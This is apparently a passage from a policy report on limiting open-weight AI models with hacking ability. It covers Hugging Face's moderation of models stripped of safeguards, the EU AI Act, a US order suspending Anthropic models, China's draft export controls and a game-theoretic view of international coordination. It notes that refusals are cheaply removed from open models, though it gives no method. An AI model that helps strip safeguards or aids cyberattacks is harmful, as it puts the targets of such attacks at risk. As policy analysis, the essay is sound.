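Once weights are public, the people who distribute altered copies matter more than the original developer. A hosting site could refuse models made for attacks, check uploads and act on complaints. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper and others, lists mistakes by distributors, developers and governments as possible contributors to such an event.

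Hugging Face already has a rule of this kind in its content policy, which bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an investigation for the publication Transformer, Stokel-Walker (2026) found that the company applies the rule unevenly. In early October it removed an altered model whose name advertised it for offensive hacking, but it left up others with similar descriptions and did not answer questions about the difference.

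The policy is hard to apply partly because it depends on what a model is designed for. Someone who removes refusals may want a model that answers more questions of every sort, and the people who make such versions say this is all they do. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, replies that a determined criminal removing safeguards alone is different from mass distribution without restriction. That is a good argument for acting against distributed copies, because most users of an altered model could not have made it. However, if a site judges a model's purpose by its description, an uploader can comply by rewording the description while the model stays available.

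Testing what uploads do would be more reliable. Stokel-Walker reports that in July the site hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated missing safeguards. If testing each one cost as much as Artificial Analysis's benchmark run on GLM-5.3, testing them all would cost about $8 million. Most are probably much smaller and cheaper to test, and few can be strong enough to matter. Testing only the 1% built on the most capable originals would cost about $80,000 at the same cost per model, which a large company could easily afford.

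A more basic problem is that some original models, such as K3.1 Pro, refuse almost nothing in hacking tests. A site that banned altered copies but kept K3.1 Pro would make it no harder to get help with an attack. Platform duties assume that the original model's refusals prevent some misuse, which is truer of GLM-5.3 than of K3.1 Pro.

The law gives sites little support. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original training computation. Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's refusals with 2,200 chip-hours, about a thousandth of what OpenAI needed to train the far smaller gpt-oss. People who remove safeguards will therefore hardly ever have a provider's duties. In practice, moderators at one company, Hugging Face, decide. Stokel-Walker notes that their decisions have drawn more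 attention since Nvidia, which organised July's letter in favour of open weights, bought the company.

### No special limits

Without special limits, developers publish what they choose, the police pursue people who break into computers, and governments focus on defence. This approach needs no capability test and treats small and large developers alike. It is the only one of the six that works the same way whatever other countries do.

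Supporters of open release need one of two claims to be true. The first is that attackers would soon have the same capability anyway. This is now largely correct for any single developer, because several companies publish models of similar strength. It is less convincing for developers as a group, since nobody would have a free copy if they all held back. The second claim is that defenders gain at least as much as attackers. This holds where vendors issue fixes quickly, but is doubtful for software that is abandoned or slow to be fixed.

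Lambert's forecast has held so far, but a government that relied on it would be wise to say in advance what would change its mind. It would also need investigators who can identify which model was used in an attack.

Özcan and colleagues think the dangers of a model may become clear only after a major misuse, and that public opinion could then turn against open models in general. This gives supporters of openness a reason to want some rules, because a modest testing requirement might protect open release from a much harsher law passed in a hurry. But it might equally make further regulation easier, as Sacks and others fear.

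### The European Union's duties for open models

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the developers of general-purpose models. It exempts most models released under free and open-source licences from most of these duties, but not models with "systemic risk", which are defined by their capabilities or the computation used to train them. Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, and protect the models against theft. By the Act's timetable, these duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

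De Gregorio points out that the meaning of "free and open-source" is disputed. A strict definition would require developers to release training data, which makers of open-weight models rarely do, and a loose one could let risky models escape scrutiny. The dispute hardly matters for the strongest models, because the exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk.

The method of identifying that risk matters more. The Act presumes it for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. OpenAI used 2.1 million chip-hours to train gpt-oss. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, a generous rate for the chips of the time, this comes to

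2.1 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁴,

which is under the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model because of what it can do, and it would need that power if efficient training produced a small model with strong attack skills. De Gregorio argues for the same flexibility in the other direction, so that a large but harmless model can avoid the extra duties.

Several duties become much less effective once a developer publishes the weights. De Gregorio, working from the third draft of the code of practice that accompanies the Act, notes that protecting unreleased weights and monitoring a model after launch do little about copies on private machines. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but that would only end the official download. That leaves the assessment before release. An honest assessment of an open-weight model has to include altered versions,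 so the Act pushes developers towards worst-case testing, but it doesn't name a score at which they must stop.

### American orders and tests

The most forceful American action concerned closed models. On 12 June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that an official had confirmed it came from the Commerce Department. To ensure it complied, Anthropic switched off both models for all customers.

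The department lifted the order on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) quotes the company's plan to begin restoring access the next day. The episode lasted 18 days and showed that a government can stop a closed model almost at once, but that doing so also cuts off defenders along with attackers.

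Informal pressure can also work quickly. Martin reports that on 8 December Anthropic announced it would block all customers from using Claude for work on breaking encryption, after reports that the National Security Agency had pressed AI companies to curb such research. This pressure would not work on a published model with the same skill, because no company could block its use.

Federal steps on open weights have been milder. The administration was weighing action in July, and CAISI has tested several Chinese models, including GLM-5.3. Officials and companies can learn from these tests what capabilities to expect, but the tests do not limit what anyone may publish. An order like the one in June would have to bind a developer before the weights were published, and Z.ai and Moonshot are outside American jurisdiction.

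### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The notice, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), invited comments until 15 November. Until a revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register before they export any of the listed technologies. EconoTimes found no final catalogue when it reported on 22 October.

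Two of China's proposed entries directly concern hacking. One would prohibit the export of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and the other would restrict the export of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. Xie and Huang (2026) report the commerce ministry's reasons in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, written for the state news agency Xinhua. The ministry says such tools could be used to attack critical infrastructure and military or government systems, and could threaten both China and humanity if non-state groups obtained them. Western advocates of withholding make much the same argument. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) links the proposal to China's competition with the United States over important technology, and China may well be motivated by both security and competition.

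The rules treat open release leniently. According to Xie and Huang, publishing AI technology as open source would qualify for automatic licensing, which lets a company export almost as soon as it files the paperwork. The controls don't cover technology that is already public, or access through an app, a website or an API (a connection that lets other software use the model). Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export.

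| Way of providing a restricted model abroad | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app or website | Not an export of the technology |
| Open-source release | Automatic licence |
| Installation on the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence may apply |
| Other installation on servers abroad | Subject to export control |

This order is an odd way to limit attacks, because it is lenient towards published weights, which no developer can monitor. It makes more sense as a policy to keep valuable technology from particular foreign buyers while Chinese models spread widely.

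Whether China would allow the export of a general coding model depends on how the rules classify it. If its ability to write exploits makes it a technology for generating malicious code, China would prohibit its export, and an automatic licence could not change that. If the entry covers only specialised tools, GLM-5.3's successors could be released as before. The ministry's spokesperson called the scope precise and limited and said that most AI technology would still move freely, which suggests the narrower reading. As with security data in training, a rule that covers only hacking tools will be hard to apply to a model that finds flaws because it understands programs.

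The interim registration has not slowed open release much. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed it for open releases by 22 October, six days after the notice. MiniMax's registration also covered models it had not yet released, according to Yicai's *MINIMAX* (2026). Registering an unreleased model records a plan to publish it, without any check of its attack score. The form has fields for the recipient, the destination country and the expected price, none of which fits a file that anyone may download free. Still, the government learns from registration who is about to publish which model, and a later rule could add a test at that point.

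### When countries have different rules

The usual objection to all of these limits is that attackers can download a model from wherever it is legal to publish one. Let *a* be the attack skill of the best open-weight model that developers in one country would publish without a rule, and *b* the best available from everywhere else. If the rule stops those developers from publishing any strong model, it lowers what attackers can download by

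max(*a* − *b*, 0).

The strongest open-weight models of late 2026 are Chinese, so for an American rule *a* is currently below *b* and the effect is zero. A Chinese rule could have a large effect. A promise by one Chinese company would have a smaller effect, because its rivals are close behind. On Artificial Analysis's combined security index, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored 64% and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 57%. If Moonshot had withheld its model, attackers choosing between these two would have been left with the DeepSeek model, which scored seven points lower.

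Supporters of limits have several answers, one of which is that a country can influence foreign developers through its market. De Gregorio notes that publishing a model on a site available in Europe is enough to bring it under the AI Act. A Chinese company that wants European customers therefore has a reason to test its models properly. But it could instead refuse to serve Europe, and an attacker there would get a copy from elsewhere. Market access can improve how developers prepare a release, but it is a weak way to stop them from releasing a model.

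Amodei proposes slowing foreign developers by limiting their access to chips and their use of distillation. These limits apply before there are any weights to publish, so they avoid the problem Khawam identified, that export controls can't control a model after release. They can lengthen the lag between closed and open models, but they don't affect what a developer does with the chips it already has.

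Saxe thinks stopping the spread of open models would take more cooperation between the US and China than they have managed on easier subjects. Whether this is right depends on what each side stands to gain. Suppose two countries can each publish a dangerous model. A country that publishes gains a benefit *g*, such as customers and influence. If either publishes, both suffer a harm *h*, because attackers everywhere can use the model. A second published model adds little further harm.

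| | Other country holds back | Other country publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −*h* |
| Publish | *g* − *h* | *g* − *h* |

A government does better by publishing if the other country publishes. If the other holds back, publishing is better only when *g* is larger than *h*. If both governments think the harm outweighs the benefit, each would prefer to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do so. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and it is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, where each side would publish whatever the other did. If either government thinks the benefit is larger, trust won't help, and the question is again how much harm open models do.

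The more developers there are, the harder it is to trust that all of them will hold back. If five companies can each publish such a model, and each independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all five do is 59%. With ten companies it is 35%. A voluntary understanding among developers would therefore be fragile, and governments would need some way to bind the companies in their own countries.

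One advantage of open weights for such an agreement is that nobody can publish them in secret. The AI Security Institute tested K3.1 Pro without access to Moonshot's laboratories, and China's institutes could test an American open-weight model the same way. A breach would be obvious within days, although the published copies would remain. Verifying a promise to test before release would take more cooperation, because outsiders would need the weights before they were published.

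Agreeing on how to measure capability is a more realistic start than agreeing on a limit. Özcan and colleagues point to the scientific advisory board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which regularly examines how new technologies affect the treaty. A similar body for AI could agree on tests and publish results for every strong model before a limit is settled. China's spokesperson said Beijing wants to work with other countries on the spread of AI technology and the risk of losing control of it. The draft catalogue at least lists malicious code and flaw discovery as capabilities to watch, and Western institutes already measure closely related skills.
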